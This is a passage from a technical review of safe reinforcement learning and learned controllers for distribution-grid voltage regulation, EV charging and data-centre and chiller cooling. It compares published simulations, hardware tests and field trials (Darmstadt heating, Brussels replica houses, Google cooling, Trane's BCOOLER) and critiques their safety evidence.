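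It can even cause a new breach while correcting an old one. Suppose node A is at 1.07 p.u. because of solar power and node B, on a heavily loaded branch, is at 0.955. Each Mvar that an inverter absorbs or injects changes the voltage by 0.02 p.u. at its own node and by 0.01 at the other. To bring A down to 1.05 on its own, A's inverter must absorb 1 Mvar, which lowers B to 0.945. B's inverter acts only once B's voltage falls below 0.95, so it cannot prevent this breach. Both nodes eventually settle inside the band, as the theorem guarantees, but a violation count would include B.

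Shi and colleagues' formulation also does not cap reactive power, so the voltage can settle outside the band at noon, when inverters have the least to spare.

*SAVER* (2021) aims for a stronger, provable guarantee that the controller respects its safety constraints during both training and deployment. The projection of Chen and colleagues is meant to provide the same guarantee, but it needs a feeder model with a known error bound, whereas the monotone response needs very little information about the feeder.

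### Training with an imitation operator

Akter and Nazaripouya (2026), in *A Human-AI Teaming Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Voltage Regulation*, add corrections during training and remove them afterwards. No person takes part. An automated module stands in for the operator and works in steps:

1. It runs each proposed action through a power-flow calculation before the action takes effect.
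2. If any voltage would leave the band of 0.95 to 1.05 p.u., it tries switching a nearby capacitor.
3. If that is not enough, it adjusts the batteries' reactive power and then their active power, using sensitivities that it estimates by making small changes in the simulator.

The learner stores the rejected action and the corrected one, with a lower reward for the rejected action. An additional training term moves the policy towards the corrected actions, and a Lagrange multiplier penalises violations.

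Akter and Nazaripouya tested the policies over 50 simulated days on a modified 13-node feeder with unbalanced phases. They switched the corrections off for these tests. Their method builds on soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard learning method.

| Policy | Voltage readings outside the band | Largest deviation from 1.00 p.u. | Line losses (kW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2.82% | 0.075 | 11.0 |
| SAC | 0.49% | 0.058 | 5.0 |
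| SAC with a multiplier | 0.41% | 0.061 | 5.4 |
| Rule-based corrections, no multiplier | 0.36% | 0.057 | 5.6 |
| Imitation operator and multiplier | 0% | 0.049 | 4.4 |

The policy appears to have learned from the corrections, since it went 50 test days without a violation after they were removed. But its worst voltage was only about 0.001 p.u. inside the limit, so a slightly different feeder or a small meter error could cause a violation. The result is also statistically compatible with violations on up to about 6% of days.

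All the policies chose their actions partly at random during the test, as in training. An operator would normally switch this randomness off, which might remove some of the other policies' violations. The published comparison does not show how much results varied between training runs, and it includes neither droop control nor optimal power flow.

The imitation operator predicts the effect of each action exactly, because it previews the action in the same simulator that then carries it out. On a real feeder, it would have to rely on an imperfect network model. A human operator might also notice things the simulator leaves out, but this experiment cannot test that.

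### Recognising unfamiliar conditions

A policy that performs well on ordinary days can perform badly on a day unlike any in its training. Zhang (2026), in *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation*, tries to detect such days and hand control to optimal power flow.

The method trains several critics, networks that each predict a distribution of possible returns (the reward still to come). If all of them predict a return between −15 and −19, the outcome is uncertain but the situation is familiar. If one predicts about −12, another −17 and a third −30, their training data probably included too few similar cases. Zhang measures this disagreement as the average squared distance between each predicted distribution and their average. When the disagreement passes a threshold, an optimiser chooses the action.

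The main test used a 907-bus European low-voltage network. The unfamiliar cases included noisy or falsified measurements, load surges, sudden losses of solar power, and household demand from London. With 11 critics, a threshold that caught 95% of unfamiliar cases would also flag 5.8% of familiar ones. A standard density-based detector did almost as well, at 5.9%.

Disagreement was much better than the standard detectors at identifying the unfamiliar cases that did harm. Its rank correlation was 0.61 with lost reward and 0.46 with extra constraint cost. The standard detectors had a slightly negative rank correlation with lost reward and a correlation of at most 0.11 with extra constraint cost.

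Zhang set the threshold using a separate set of states in which the policy performed badly. With a threshold that missed 10% of those states, the optimiser took over in 75.8% of test episodes and removed 94% of the excess constraint cost in the critical states. With one that missed 20%, it took over in 61.5% of episodes and removed 88%. Many of these episodes were probably unusual by design, so the optimiser should be needed less often in normal service. However, the safety gain depends on the optimiser, which needs the network model that learning was meant to replace.

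Zhang also combines voltage violations and overloaded equipment in one safety cost, so the policy can trade one for the other. Raising the voltage weight from 0.75 to 2 times the overload weight cut voltage violations from 0.0071 to 0.0023 p.u. but increased average overload from 3.2 to 9.1 percentage points. The overload figures varied widely between runs. An operator with a firm limit on each would need separate multipliers.

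### Comparison with droop control and optimal power flow

A droop curve needs no training, but Feng and colleagues note that badly chosen gains can make the voltage oscillate. Both droop curves and learned controllers therefore need a check on their slope.

Droop control sets the amount of reactive power based on the present voltage, while the stability-constrained policy sets how fast that amount changes. For example, a node might be at 1.06 p.u. without control, with each Mvar absorbed lowering its voltage by 0.02 p.u. A droop controller that absorbs 25 Mvar per p.u. above 1.05 would bring the voltage down only to about 1.057, because it absorbs less as the voltage falls. The stability-constrained policy would keep increasing absorption until the voltage returned to 1.05.

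A droop curve with the same slope but starting at 1.02 settles at about 1.047, inside the band. It also absorbs reactive power when the voltage is already acceptable, which can increase line losses. Tuning can therefore solve the safety problem in this example, with some loss of efficiency. Comparing the learned controller with a poorly tuned curve would overstate its advantage, which is also a risk in the MAPDN study.

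Learning made recovery faster and lowered the control cost, but the linear controller in Shi and colleagues' comparison can have the same stability guarantee. A straight line with a negative slope is monotone, so it meets the stability condition if the slope is suitable.

Optimal power flow is a stronger baseline when the model is accurate and there is time to solve the problem. In Zhang's main test, a model predictive controller with offline solutions broke no limits and had an average reward of −16.53. The best learned policy in the comparison of penalty weights scored −17.58, about 6% worse, with small violations. On large feeders the optimiser may be too slow, as Wang and colleagues found with their 24-hour planner. But their one-hour optimiser solved the 123-node feeder without a violation, so an operator with a good model has a safe alternative to learning even on a feeder of that size.

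### Switched feeders, lost meters and unbalanced phases

Utilities reconnect feeders for repairs or to relieve overloaded lines, which changes how voltage responds to every device. None of the tests by Wang and colleagues, Akter and Nazaripouya, or Zhang changed the network layout, so the likely effects have to be inferred from how each method works.

Wang and colleagues' policy is probably the most vulnerable to a switch, because it receives the power at each node, the device positions and the time, but no voltages. After a switch, the same loads can produce quite different voltages, and the policy would still choose the same taps. It would need new training data before it could correct the mistake.

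Akter and Nazaripouya's policy receives voltages on every phase, which gives some indication that conditions have changed, but it learned its responses on one network layout. In Zhang's method, a change of layout might increase disagreement between the critics and trigger the fallback optimiser. The optimiser will still calculate settings for the old layout, though, unless someone has updated its network model.

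The monotone response depends least on the feeder's layout. Its continuous-time proof covers any tree-shaped feeder with positive line reactances, so it still holds when the utility switches from one such layout to another. The step-by-step version is safe only if its slope limit allows for the most sensitive layout the utility might use. *Online learning for robust voltage control under uncertain grid topology* (2023) addresses this problem.

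Losing a meter also has a limited effect under the monotone rule, because each inverter uses only its own voltage. If one inverter loses its reading and holds its output constant, the proof still applies to the others. But the voltage at the affected node can stay outside the band, because no other inverter responds to it. A biased meter makes its inverter settle at the wrong voltage.

A central policy's performance can drop much more. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inverter-based Volt-Var Control* (2024) studies a grid with measurements from only some locations. Even late in training, only 5% to 10% of episodes had no violations, although the violation rate in the other episodes was low. The paper attributes the remaining violations to conflicts between reducing losses and controlling voltage, so missing measurements may not be the main cause.

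Zhang tested corrupted measurements. Disagreement between critics rose clearly with strong random noise, and it generally rose as a simulated attacker altered the readings further. This disagreement is a useful warning, but an optimiser that takes over may receive the same false readings. It would need a second source of data or a cautious default setting that does not depend on the suspect meters.

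Some of the studies also assume phase balance. Zhang gives all three phases equal loads and generation, as does HetGPS's simulator. Feng and colleagues' three-phase model allows different power on each phase but assumes that the voltages are nearly balanced. Akter and Nazaripouya calculate each phase separately, which makes their small feeder more realistic in this respect than Zhang's much larger one.

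## Tests on laboratory equipment and in field pilots

Few research groups have let a learned controller run physical equipment for charging or voltage regulation. The most complete comparison between a simulator and the physical system comes from a related task, heating a factory. Charging tests have used a substitute instead of a real car, and a German laboratory test of voltage control simulated all of the grid except one physical connection.

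### A heating network in a research factory

In *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems*, Lademann, Vincent and colleagues (2026) analyse a trial at the ETA Research Factory of the Technical University of Darmstadt. Two combined heat and power (CHP) units and a gas boiler heat water for production machines and the building. The CHP units also generate electricity, which the factory uses or sells. The controller can charge and discharge one storage tank, which lets the CHP units run when electricity prices are high. A second, passive tank sits between the heat producers and the consumers. Its upper part should be at 70°C during production and 55°C when only the building needs heat.

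The policy trained in a simulator that modelled both the plant's machines and its local control logic. Lademann and colleagues calibrated the simulator with plant data, and in a two-day check its energy totals differed from the measured ones by 6% for electricity and 5% for gas. Several calibrated parameters reached the edge of their allowed ranges, which they take as a sign of remaining errors in the model or the measurements. The energy totals are also weak evidence that the simulator predicts temperatures accurately, because a model that delivers the right amount of heat an hour late can still match the total.

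Every three minutes, the policy chooses one of three settings for each of four components, which gives 81 combinations. The boiler and the two combined units can be off or run at one of two preset temperatures, and the tank can charge, discharge or stand idle. The group derived these settings from the existing rules to keep the plant stable, but they rule out finer adjustments that might have saved more. An action mask, which removes forbidden choices before the policy picks one, keeps each combined unit running for at least three hours. This is stricter than the three-hour average the manufacturer asks for.

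The policy works at the supervisory level, and local controllers still operate the pumps and valves. The temperature in the middle of the passive tank must stay within 45–85°C during production and 40–85°C otherwise. If it leaves this range, the old rules take over until it returns.

### Ninety simulated days and three real ones

The table compares the policy with the old rules over 90 simulated days and three days on the plant. A kelvin (K) is the same size as a degree Celsius.

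| | Simulation, rules | Simulation, RL | Plant, rules | Plant, RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost (ct/kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Shortfall below target temperature (K) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency | 69.7% | 72.1% | 74.7% | 72.4% |
| Mean run time of combined units (hours) | 15.6 | 4.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 |
| CO₂ emissions (g/kWh) | 266.2 | 242.3 | 279.6 | 275.8 |

In simulation, RL cut the operating cost by 18% compared with the rule-based controller and kept the water slightly closer to its target. On the plant, RL's operating cost was about 4% higher than the rule-based controller's, and the water fell short of its target by three times as much. RL's total reward, which it was trained to maximise, was also much lower (−297 against −95).

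Both in simulation and on the plant, the policy kept the storage tank constantly active, switched it often between charging and discharging, and never used the second combined unit. Lademann and colleagues think this steadied the temperature but made little use of changing electricity prices. They suggest that the policy lacked forecasts, that the reward may have given too little weight to long-term savings, and that discounting reduced the value of later rewards.

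These explanations apply equally to the simulator, where the same behaviour outperformed the rule-based controller, so they can explain why the savings were not larger but not why they disappeared. Lademann and colleagues attribute the disappearance to the simulator but do not identify which part was wrong. The storage tank model is a plausible source of the error. The policy relied heavily on the tank, and three temperature sensors cannot establish how much heat a tank holds when the water forms layers. If frequent switching mixed the layers more in the real tank than in the simulated one, the water at the top would have been cooler than it was in training.

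The trial was short, at three days, and the group could reproduce the production schedule, heat demand and electricity demand for both controllers, but not the starting temperatures. A cubic metre of water that starts 10°C hotter holds almost 12 kWh of extra heat that is not counted in the run's costs. Dividing costs by energy makes the runs easier to compare but does not remove this advantage, which could account for a difference of 0.3 ct/kWh. Starting temperature is less likely to explain the extra 2.4 K of shortfall, since the effect of a cold start should fade over three days. The run-time figure is weak evidence either way, because only about six runs of 10.8 hours fit into 72 hours.

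The fallback controller did not prevent the shortfall because its rules take over only when the middle of the tank falls below 45°C, whereas the target during production is 70°C at the top. A policy could therefore deliver water several degrees too cool for days without triggering the fallback. A second threshold closer to the target would protect the service as well as the equipment. Lademann and colleagues report that the policy ran stably, but not how often the fallback intervened, so it is unclear how much of that stability came from the policy.

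The trial is part of a larger benchmarking study by the same group. The study's published data set, *Supplementary Material: Real-World Benchmarking of Control Strategies in an Industrial Energy System* (Lademann, Clement and colleagues, 2026), also contains simulated and physical experiments with MPC and with a market-based controller, in which the machines bid to supply heat. If MPC lost as much performance as RL between simulator and plant, the model would be the main problem, whereas a smaller loss would suggest that the problem was the learned policy.

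### From heating to cooling

A large cooling plant has much in common with this network. A supervisory controller chooses setpoints, chillers need minimum run times, some sites store chilled water, and the operator has only a few temperature sensors. A learned cooling controller could lose its simulated savings in the same way. Much of the network's economics does not apply, because a cooling plant normally has no electricity to sell.

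The gap could be wider in cooling. The Darmstadt group chose this network because outdoor conditions hardly affect it, which made repeatable experiments possible. A cooling tower's performance depends directly on outdoor temperature and humidity, so its simulator must account for more and trials are harder to compare. The group has also studied cooling for a chemical and pharmaceutical site, but only in simulation.

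In a server hall, the effect of a 3.5 K error would also depend on the target inlet temperature. If the target were 22°C, the air would reach 25.5°C, still within ASHRAE's recommended range. If the operator set it to 30°C to save energy, the air would reach 33.5°C, above the allowable limit for class A1 hardware.

### Charging in four replica houses

The longest physical test with a charging task took place in Brussels from April to June 2024. Ruddick, Ceusters and colleagues (2024), in *Real-world validation of safe reinforcement learning*, built the electrical circuits of four houses, each with a real battery, solar panels, inverter and metered grid connection. Electric heaters simulated the household appliances and the car charger by following recorded household demand and charging sessions, and a formula reduced the charging power as the simulated car battery filled. The test therefore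 could not cover faults in communication with a car, or a car that draws less current than the charger offers.

The test compared four controllers. One was an RL controller that had first imitated three months of rule-based operation and continued to learn during the test. The other three were a set of simple rules, MPC and a decision tree optimised in simulation. The controllers rotated between houses every afternoon so that none had the advantage of a better battery, and each ran for 12 usable days in every house. A safety filter checked all four every five seconds against a grid limit of 9.2 kW.

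| Controller | Electricity cost | Energy above the grid limit |
|---|---|---|
| RL | €216.1 | 593.9 Wh |
| Simple rules | €171.7 | 408.4 Wh |
| MPC | €172.8 | 295.5 Wh |
| Decision tree | €171.7 | 27.1 Wh |

RL cost about a quarter more than the others, partly because it was still exploring. Its results moved closer to the best possible in three of the four houses. In an earlier simulation, a similar learner took about two years to match MPC. Ruddick and colleagues estimate that learning at that pace would cost €334 per house, which might still be cheaper than having an engineer build an MPC model. The estimate assumes steady improvement, and 12 days per house is hardly enough to confirm that.

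The excess under RL was small, equivalent to exceeding the limit by 1 kW for about 45 seconds a day, but every controller exceeded the limit even with the filter running. One cause was the batteries' behaviour at low charge, which Ruddick and colleagues could not find described in the manufacturers' documents. One battery stopped discharging below 10% and would not start again until it had charged back above that level. The filter allowed too much load because its calculations included power that the battery did not deliver. Other causes were poorly calibrated heaters and meters that were not synchronised with each other. The decision tree had the least excess, largely because it charged the car more gently and seldom came near the limit.

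A more serious error was that the filter limited active power, whereas the current through a circuit breaker depends on apparent power, √(active² + reactive²). The heaters and their dimmers drew more reactive power than expected. In measurements, the breaker's limit of 9.2 kVA corresponded to only about 8.7 kW of active power, which implies about 3 kvar of reactive power. With the same reactive power, the 9.2 kW that the filter allowed would be about 9.7 kVA. The main breaker of one house tripped, and the researchers corrected the filter halfway through the experiment.

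They discarded 19 days because of faults, including two for this breaker and six for an undersized breaker in the heater circuit. Server restarts, unresponsive batteries and missing meter data accounted for most of the other 11. The energy totals in the table therefore leave out the days when breakers tripped.

Once Ruddick and colleagues had reproduced the known programming errors in MPC, simulated and measured costs differed by 1% to 4.5% for all four controllers. But the simulator worked in quarter-hour steps and calculated only active power, so it could not have predicted the tripped breaker. An accurate cost forecast therefore does not show that a simulator represents the safety limit correctly.

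In Switzerland, the research institute Empa tested a policy that controlled both room heating and two-way car charging. *AI for electricity distribution* (Klose, 2021) describes a week in February 2020 when the policy heated one student bedroom while a 100 kWh stationary battery stood in for the car. The room used 27% less heating energy than the bedroom next door, where fixed rules controlled the heating. *Data-driven control of room temperature and bidirectional EV charging* (Svetozarevic, Baumann and colleagues, 2021) reports savings of up to 30% over three weeks. Both figures are for heating, so they are not evidence that the policy would charge a real car on time or stay within a transformer limit. Klose mentions no safety filter or fallback controller.

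### One physical connection to a simulated grid

Power hardware-in-the-loop testing connects real power equipment to a grid that a computer simulates in real time. The German Aerospace Center used it in *Reactive Power Control of a Converter in a Hardware-Based Environment* (2022) with a simulated low-voltage grid of ten connection points. Two 30 kVA power amplifiers represented one of these points in hardware. The first reproduced the grid's voltage, and the second acted as the converter that the policy controlled.

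The policy set the converter's reactive power once a second and trained for 10,000 seconds (just under three hours). The test afterwards lasted about half an hour. The researchers first measured the range of power in which the equipment ran stably, then relied on keeping commands within that range. They describe no filter or fallback controller that could override the policy.

The hardware was harder to control than a software model of the same grid. Holding the voltage at its nominal value took about 50% more reactive power, probably because of capacitors in the amplifiers. When the converter fed in 3 kW without voltage control, the voltage rose to about 1.004 p.u. in software but above 1.006 p.u. on the hardware. The hardware also took one second longer to respond, which is the interval between the policy's actions. With that delay, a policy tuned in the software model might oscillate on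 the hardware.

The experiment did not test that transfer, because the researchers trained one policy in software and another on the hardware. The software policy kept the voltage within 0.005 p.u. of nominal throughout its test. The hardware policy sometimes let the voltage leave this band, mainly when the converter was feeding in little power. The band was a training target, far narrower than the 10% tolerance of real grids. The voltage never came near the 10% limit, so these lapses affected accuracy but did not breach safety. Both policies were still improving when training ended.

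The results show that a policy can learn on physical power equipment within a few hours. They include no comparison with droop control, and a test on a single converter cannot reveal the oscillations that several converters can cause together.

### Pilots that are easily mistaken for RL

Hardware tests of voltage control are more common for methods other than RL. The US National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL) connected five physical solar inverters to a simulated Hawaiian feeder with more than 2,000 nodes and ran it for two hours, aiming to keep voltages within 0.95–1.03 p.u. An optimiser chose the settings. *Hardware-in-the-Loop Evaluation of an Advanced Distributed Energy Resource Management Algorithm* also covers online optimisation with physical inverters. *Distribution Voltage Regulation Using Extremum Seeking Control With Power Hardware-in-the-Loop* (2018) covers a method that makes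 small changes to an inverter's output and follows whichever direction improves the result. Like RL, this method learns from the response, but it does not train a policy for different states of the grid.

The phrase "real-world" can also mislead. In *Two-Timescale Voltage Control in Distribution Grids Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the "real-world" feeder is a computer model of a 47-bus feeder belonging to Southern California Edison. *Computationally efficient joint coordination of multiple electric vehicle charging points* (2022) uses real records from the ten busiest stations in a public charging network, but the policy did not control any of the chargers. Recorded sessions make the arrivals realistic, but they do not test how cars, chargers and transformers respond to commands.

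Project plans are similarly weak evidence. The Austrian project DIVERGENT planned to build a demonstrator with an onboard car charger and automated supply equipment, according to its funding agency, FFG. The final report from Klimafonds (2024) describes an RL controller for two-way charging that the project evaluated in a simulation of the grid, solar panels, batteries and cars.

Su and colleagues list public deployments in gas turbines, building and data-centre cooling, and coal-fired boilers, but none in voltage regulation or car charging. The boiler project, DeepThermal, used a CMDP with Lagrange multipliers. It was trained on one to two years of operating records and ran in four Chinese power stations. In experiments of 60 to 90 minutes, combustion efficiency rose by at most 0.52% from its starting value. This is a rare physical test of the Lagrangian approach, but an improvement on the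 starting value is weaker evidence than a comparison with the old controller under the same load.

Trials in buildings have lasted longer. Ruddick and colleagues cite a three-month test of radiant heating in an office and a year-long test of heating control in a three-storey university building. In both, the policy trained offline before it controlled the building. Cooling researchers also have physical test beds, including one with 22 servers, and access to working plants.

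Charging and voltage regulation lag behind partly because of cost. Zhou, Tavallaie and colleagues point out in *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2026) that most research groups cannot afford to build or gain access to such systems. They also warn that a learner on a live grid could operate several breakers too quickly and cause a short circuit, a fire or a widespread power cut. The experiment in the Brussels houses avoided most of this danger by running behind its own breakers, where the load that lost power was a bank of heaters.

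## Learned controllers in working cooling plants

Of the three tasks, cooling has by far the longest published record of learned controllers in working plants. That record covers energy in much more detail than safety. Ullah and colleagues find that the algorithms have advanced faster than the evidence from deployment.

### From advice to automatic control at Google

Google began with a system that recommended actions to human operators, who decided whether to carry them out. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes neural networks trained on temperatures, pump speeds and setpoints from thousands of sensors. One group of networks predicted the site's power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is the building's total energy use divided by the energy its computers use. Two other groups predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, so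 the system could check its recommendations against the operating limits.

The recommendations cut cooling energy by 40%, which lowered the site's overhead (the energy not used for computing) by 15%. At a site with a PUE of 1.10, a 15% cut in overhead would lower the PUE to 1.085 and the total electricity bill by about 1.4%.

The published evidence is a graph of one typical test day. PUE dropped when the recommendations were switched on and rose again when they were switched off. Switching within a day is a good way to show an effect, but one day is not enough to establish an average saving or a safety record. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) attributes to Lazic and colleagues the criticism that the 40% figure was neither peer-reviewed nor reproducible. The criticism is accurate, but it does not appear in Lazic and colleagues' paper.

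Operators found the advice useful but laborious to follow, and asked for an automatic version. Gamble and Gao (2018) describe it in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*. Every five minutes, a program in the cloud reads the state of the plant, predicts how much energy different combinations of settings would use, and sends back the best combination that meets the safety limits. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) reported that the program was managing cooling at several data centres by itself.

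Gamble and Gao list eight safeguards. Before an action takes effect, the program rejects options it has little confidence in, and both the cloud software and the plant's local controller check the chosen action against their own limits. While in control, the program stays in constant contact with the plant, and a monitor watches for breaches. If one occurs, the plant automatically switches to a neutral state, gradually enough to avoid sudden changes. The old rules remain available as a backup, and operators can override the program at any time.

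These layers protect against different software errors, but some probably rely on the same sensors. If a temperature sensor sticks at a low reading, the prediction, both checks and the monitor could all miss an overheating room.

At launch, the automatic system used 12% less energy per unit of cooling than the historical baseline. Nine months later, it used about 30% less than the baseline. Gamble and Gao attribute the improvement to additional data, but weather, server load and maintenance may also have changed since the baseline period. Gamble and Gao had restricted the system to a narrow operating range, giving up some savings for safety.

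They describe the system as safe but do not say how many breaches, automatic switches to the neutral state or operator overrides occurred. Those counts would be useful to another operator, because each automatic switch means that a safeguard caught a mistake by the program.

### Three hours of exploration on a server floor

Lazic and colleagues, also at Google, controlled the fans and water valves that cool the air on a server floor. Their controller started with a model that predicted no change, then explored for three hours. Every 30 seconds, it changed each fan speed and valve opening by a small random amount. Each setting had to stay within a range that past operation had shown to be safe, and the change per step was limited.

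This limits each setting but not combinations of settings, so the floor could still get too warm if every fan and valve were near its minimum at once. That is unlikely within three hours because the settings of dozens of units change independently.

The resulting linear model predicts temperatures and pressures from the last two and a half minutes of nearby readings and settings. The controller uses the model for MPC and replans every 30 seconds. The limits on fans and valves are hard constraints, but temperature has only a target, with a penalty on the squared distance from it.

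Lazic and colleagues also fitted the same kind of model to a week of records from the old PID controllers, 56 times as much data. The controller using this model cost 7% more to run and strayed further from its targets. The PID controllers had kept conditions so steady that their records contained little information about what other settings would do.

The new controller cost 6% less to run than the PID loops when given the same targets, and about 9% less when it controlled the cold-aisle temperature directly. But when the incoming water was cool and the servers were lightly loaded, its cost was about 12% higher than that of the PID loops, by the controller's own cost measure.

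Each version of the new controller ran for about a day, which is too short to establish a safety record. The cost comparison with the PID loops also uses only the data recorded when temperature and pressure were close to their targets, about 74% of the total. This makes the costs easier to compare, but it leaves out the larger deviations, which matter most for safety.

The controller also uses the median reading from each group of neighbouring sensors. This protects it from a single faulty sensor but can hide a real hot spot. If three sensors read 24°C, 24°C and 33°C, the median is 24°C even if the 33°C reading is correct.

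### Whether these systems count as RL

Neither Google announcement uses the term "reinforcement learning", but others soon did. Irpan (2018), who had worked at Google Brain, searched for practical uses of deep RL and found only two good candidates, one of which was Google's data-centre project. *Reinforcement Learning Applications* (Li, 2019) lists Google's work on cooling among the successes of RL. Jim Gao co-wrote both announcements and later co-founded the company Phaidra. In Sequoia Capital's *Phaidra's Jim Gao on Building the Fourth Industrial Revolution with Reinforcement Learning*, he recalls that the project grew out of an email proposing RL for data centres.

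The 2016 system is a borderline case of RL, because it learned to predict efficiency from past records and people chose what to do with its recommendations. The case for calling the 2018 system RL is stronger. Luo and colleagues used a similar algorithm and explain why they regard it as RL. Each day, their networks re-estimate the energy use that follows each action, using data that the controller itself has generated, and the controller then favours the actions with the lowest estimates. Many RL methods alternate in this way between estimating the results of actions and improving the choice of actions.

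Lazic and colleagues call their controller RL too. It learns how the plant responds but does not learn a policy from rewards, so "MPC with a learned model" describes it more precisely. One conference reviewer called their paper an interesting application of RL, while another described it as existing techniques applied to a data centre.

What these controllers are called matters less than how they are kept safe. None of them uses a CMDP with a Lagrange multiplier. Google's automatic system relies on action checks and a fallback, so its years of operation, however safe, don't show that a CMDP's limit on average cost would protect a plant.

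### Choosing among 100,000 actions

The two Trane trials are the best-documented test of this approach. Luo and colleagues ran their controller, BCOOLER, on chiller plants at a university and at a complex with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. Neither site was a data centre. Cooling demand in these buildings changes more often than in Google's data centres, but a brief lapse in cooling usually affects people's comfort rather than servers.

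Every five minutes, BCOOLER chooses an action in four steps:

1. It generates about 100,000 combinations of settings that satisfy the limits on actions. Without those limits, even a coarse grid would contain about 10 million.
2. Ten neural networks predict the plant's average power use over the next 15 minutes for each combination. They also predict the highest or lowest value that each of 24 limited readings will reach.
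3. BCOOLER discards any combination that could break a limit on a reading, after allowing for disagreement between the networks.
4. It usually picks the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use, with a penalty for disagreement. In 5% of decisions, it explores by choosing at random, with a preference for promising but uncertain options.

The allowance for disagreement in step 3 is one standard deviation of the ten predictions. Suppose a water temperature must stay below 7.0°C and the average prediction for its peak is 6.8°C. If the standard deviation is 0.1°C, the action passes, because 6.9°C is below the limit. If the standard deviation is 0.3°C, the action fails, because 7.1°C is above the limit. The controller explores only among actions that pass this test.

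Predicting the peak avoids the weakness of Safari-2, the simulated controller that checked a 15-minute average. But disagreement between networks measures only part of the possible error. All ten learn from the same sensors, so if a sensor is biased, their predictions can be very similar but wrong.

Some actions also have effects that last well beyond 15 minutes. To avoid wear, the plant must not switch chillers on and off more than once every two hours, so turning one off is safe only if the others can meet demand for that long. Luo and colleagues used rules based on engineering knowledge and past data to make this decision, and used the networks to choose the other settings.

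### Networks that ignored the controls

The old controller followed fixed rules, so many settings hardly varied in its records. Early versions of the networks could therefore predict energy use well from the weather and cooling load without using the settings, a problem that ordinary accuracy scores did not reveal. This would be a serious fault for a safety filter, which cannot tell a safe action from an unsafe one if the predicted temperature does not depend on the action.

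Luo and colleagues detected the problem by changing one setting in a recorded situation and checking how the prediction changed. They compared the changes with a few dozen relationships they had established from engineering knowledge and past data. For example, running two chillers at low load should use more energy than running one. The average error on these tests became their main criterion for deciding whether to deploy a new model.

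Choosing the inputs carefully helped, but the networks still failed to learn the effect of some pumps. The team therefore trained them only on data collected while BCOOLER was in control, although it had about ten times as much from when the old rules ran the plant. The team had no accurate simulator, so the networks had to learn from the working plant, which produced only roughly 300 new examples a day.

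### Limits that conflict

Some of the 59 limits on actions and 24 limits on readings were simple, such as the highest permitted setpoint for a chiller. Others combined several readings with values that the facility manager had set and might change later. One temperature limit was a nested formula that used six other quantities.

Limits that are each reasonable can be impossible to satisfy together. Suppose one rule requires a water flow of at least 120 litres a second when two chillers run, and another forbids changes of more than 10 litres a second in one step. If the flow is 100 litres a second when the second chiller starts, no flow in the next step satisfies both rules.

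The team found such conflicts when filtering sometimes left BCOOLER with no actions to choose from. In those cases, it returned control to the old rules. Control also went back automatically if a breach exceeded a set tolerance, and staff from either side could switch BCOOLER off. A person at Trane then had to switch it back on, so the plant could not switch repeatedly between the two controllers on its own.

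The old rule-based controller was not subject to the new limits, however. Luo and colleagues compared the two controllers' decisions and found several cases in which the old one had taken actions that BCOOLER was forbidden to take. It had also broken some of the limits on readings. They concluded that some limits were too strict and worked with Trane to relax them.

Luo and colleagues report that BCOOLER met the limits on readings most of the time, at a rate comparable to the old controller's. Some of those limits changed during the trials. This was probably sensible, but it makes the safety result harder to interpret, because the rate does not measure performance against one fixed standard. The result shows that BCOOLER was about as safe as the controller it replaced, but not that it kept every reading within its limit.

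### Sensor drift

When only one chiller in a plant is running, the water temperature at its outlet should nearly match the temperature in the shared pipe downstream. At one plant, the two sensors often gave different readings because their calibration had drifted.

BCOOLER learned to correct for this. In one case, the shared pipe had a limit of 45°F (7.2°C), and a chiller's sensor read 2°F higher than the pipe's. A setpoint of 45°F therefore produced water at 43°F in the pipe. BCOOLER raised the setpoint to 47°F, which brought the water in the pipe to 45°F and avoided unnecessary cooling.

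The correction saves energy only while the sensors' error stays the same. If a technician recalibrates the chiller's sensor, a setpoint of 47°F will produce water at 47°F, which breaks the limit. The networks retrain daily, but one day adds only about 300 examples to the thousands they already have, so the old correction could persist for some time. The filter would not prevent the violation, because it uses the same networks.

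The correction also depends on which sensor is wrong. If the pipe's sensor reads 2°F too low and the chiller's is accurate, the water is at 47°F, even though the controller records no breach. Recalibrating the sensors repeatedly, or adding a second sensor for the quantity subject to the limit, would protect the plant better than training the controller further.

Luo and colleagues also found missing readings, stuck sensors and values in the wrong units. Automatic checks caught many of these faults, but the team discovered others only by watching BCOOLER closely or noticing that the plant had switched it off.

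### Savings of 9% and 13%

Each trial lasted three months. BCOOLER and the old controller alternated, usually daily, so both operated in similar weather. Luo and colleagues left out the first two hours after each changeover and compared hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. BCOOLER used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other.

This is a much stronger comparison than Google's historical baseline. The old rules had also been improved before the trials, so savings at an ordinary plant might be larger. However, the figures cover only part of a year, and savings were smaller when the weather was hot and demand high, because the controller has fewer choices when equipment is near full capacity. Good results in mild weather are therefore weak evidence of how the controller would behave on the hottest days, when a cooling mistake is most dangerous.

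The team changed the software, the limits and the training data during the trials. They could not test each safeguard separately in the time available, so the trials do not show which one prevented the most breaches.

### Learning from logs in a Chinese data centre

Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy entirely on the records of the old PID controllers, without exploration. They tested it in two server rooms of a large commercial data centre that hosts a video-sharing site. The rooms had 10 and 11 air-cooling units, and the policy set each unit's fan speed and valve opening every five minutes.

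Lazic and colleagues had found such records too uniform to learn from well, as had Luo and colleagues. Zhan and colleagues had more records, 15 months from one room and 20 from the other, but these still covered a narrow range of settings. The team compensated for this in three ways.

The first was a graph neural network, a model built around a map of which parts of the room affect each other. The map connects each temperature sensor to neighbouring sensors and nearby cooling units, so the model does not have to learn from limited data that a fan at one end of the room has little effect at the other.

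The second was a condition called time-reversal symmetry. One part of the model predicts how the room's state will change over the next step, and another predicts the change backwards from the later state. If the first predicts a rise of 0.4°C, the second should predict a fall of 0.4°C. Training penalises any mismatch:
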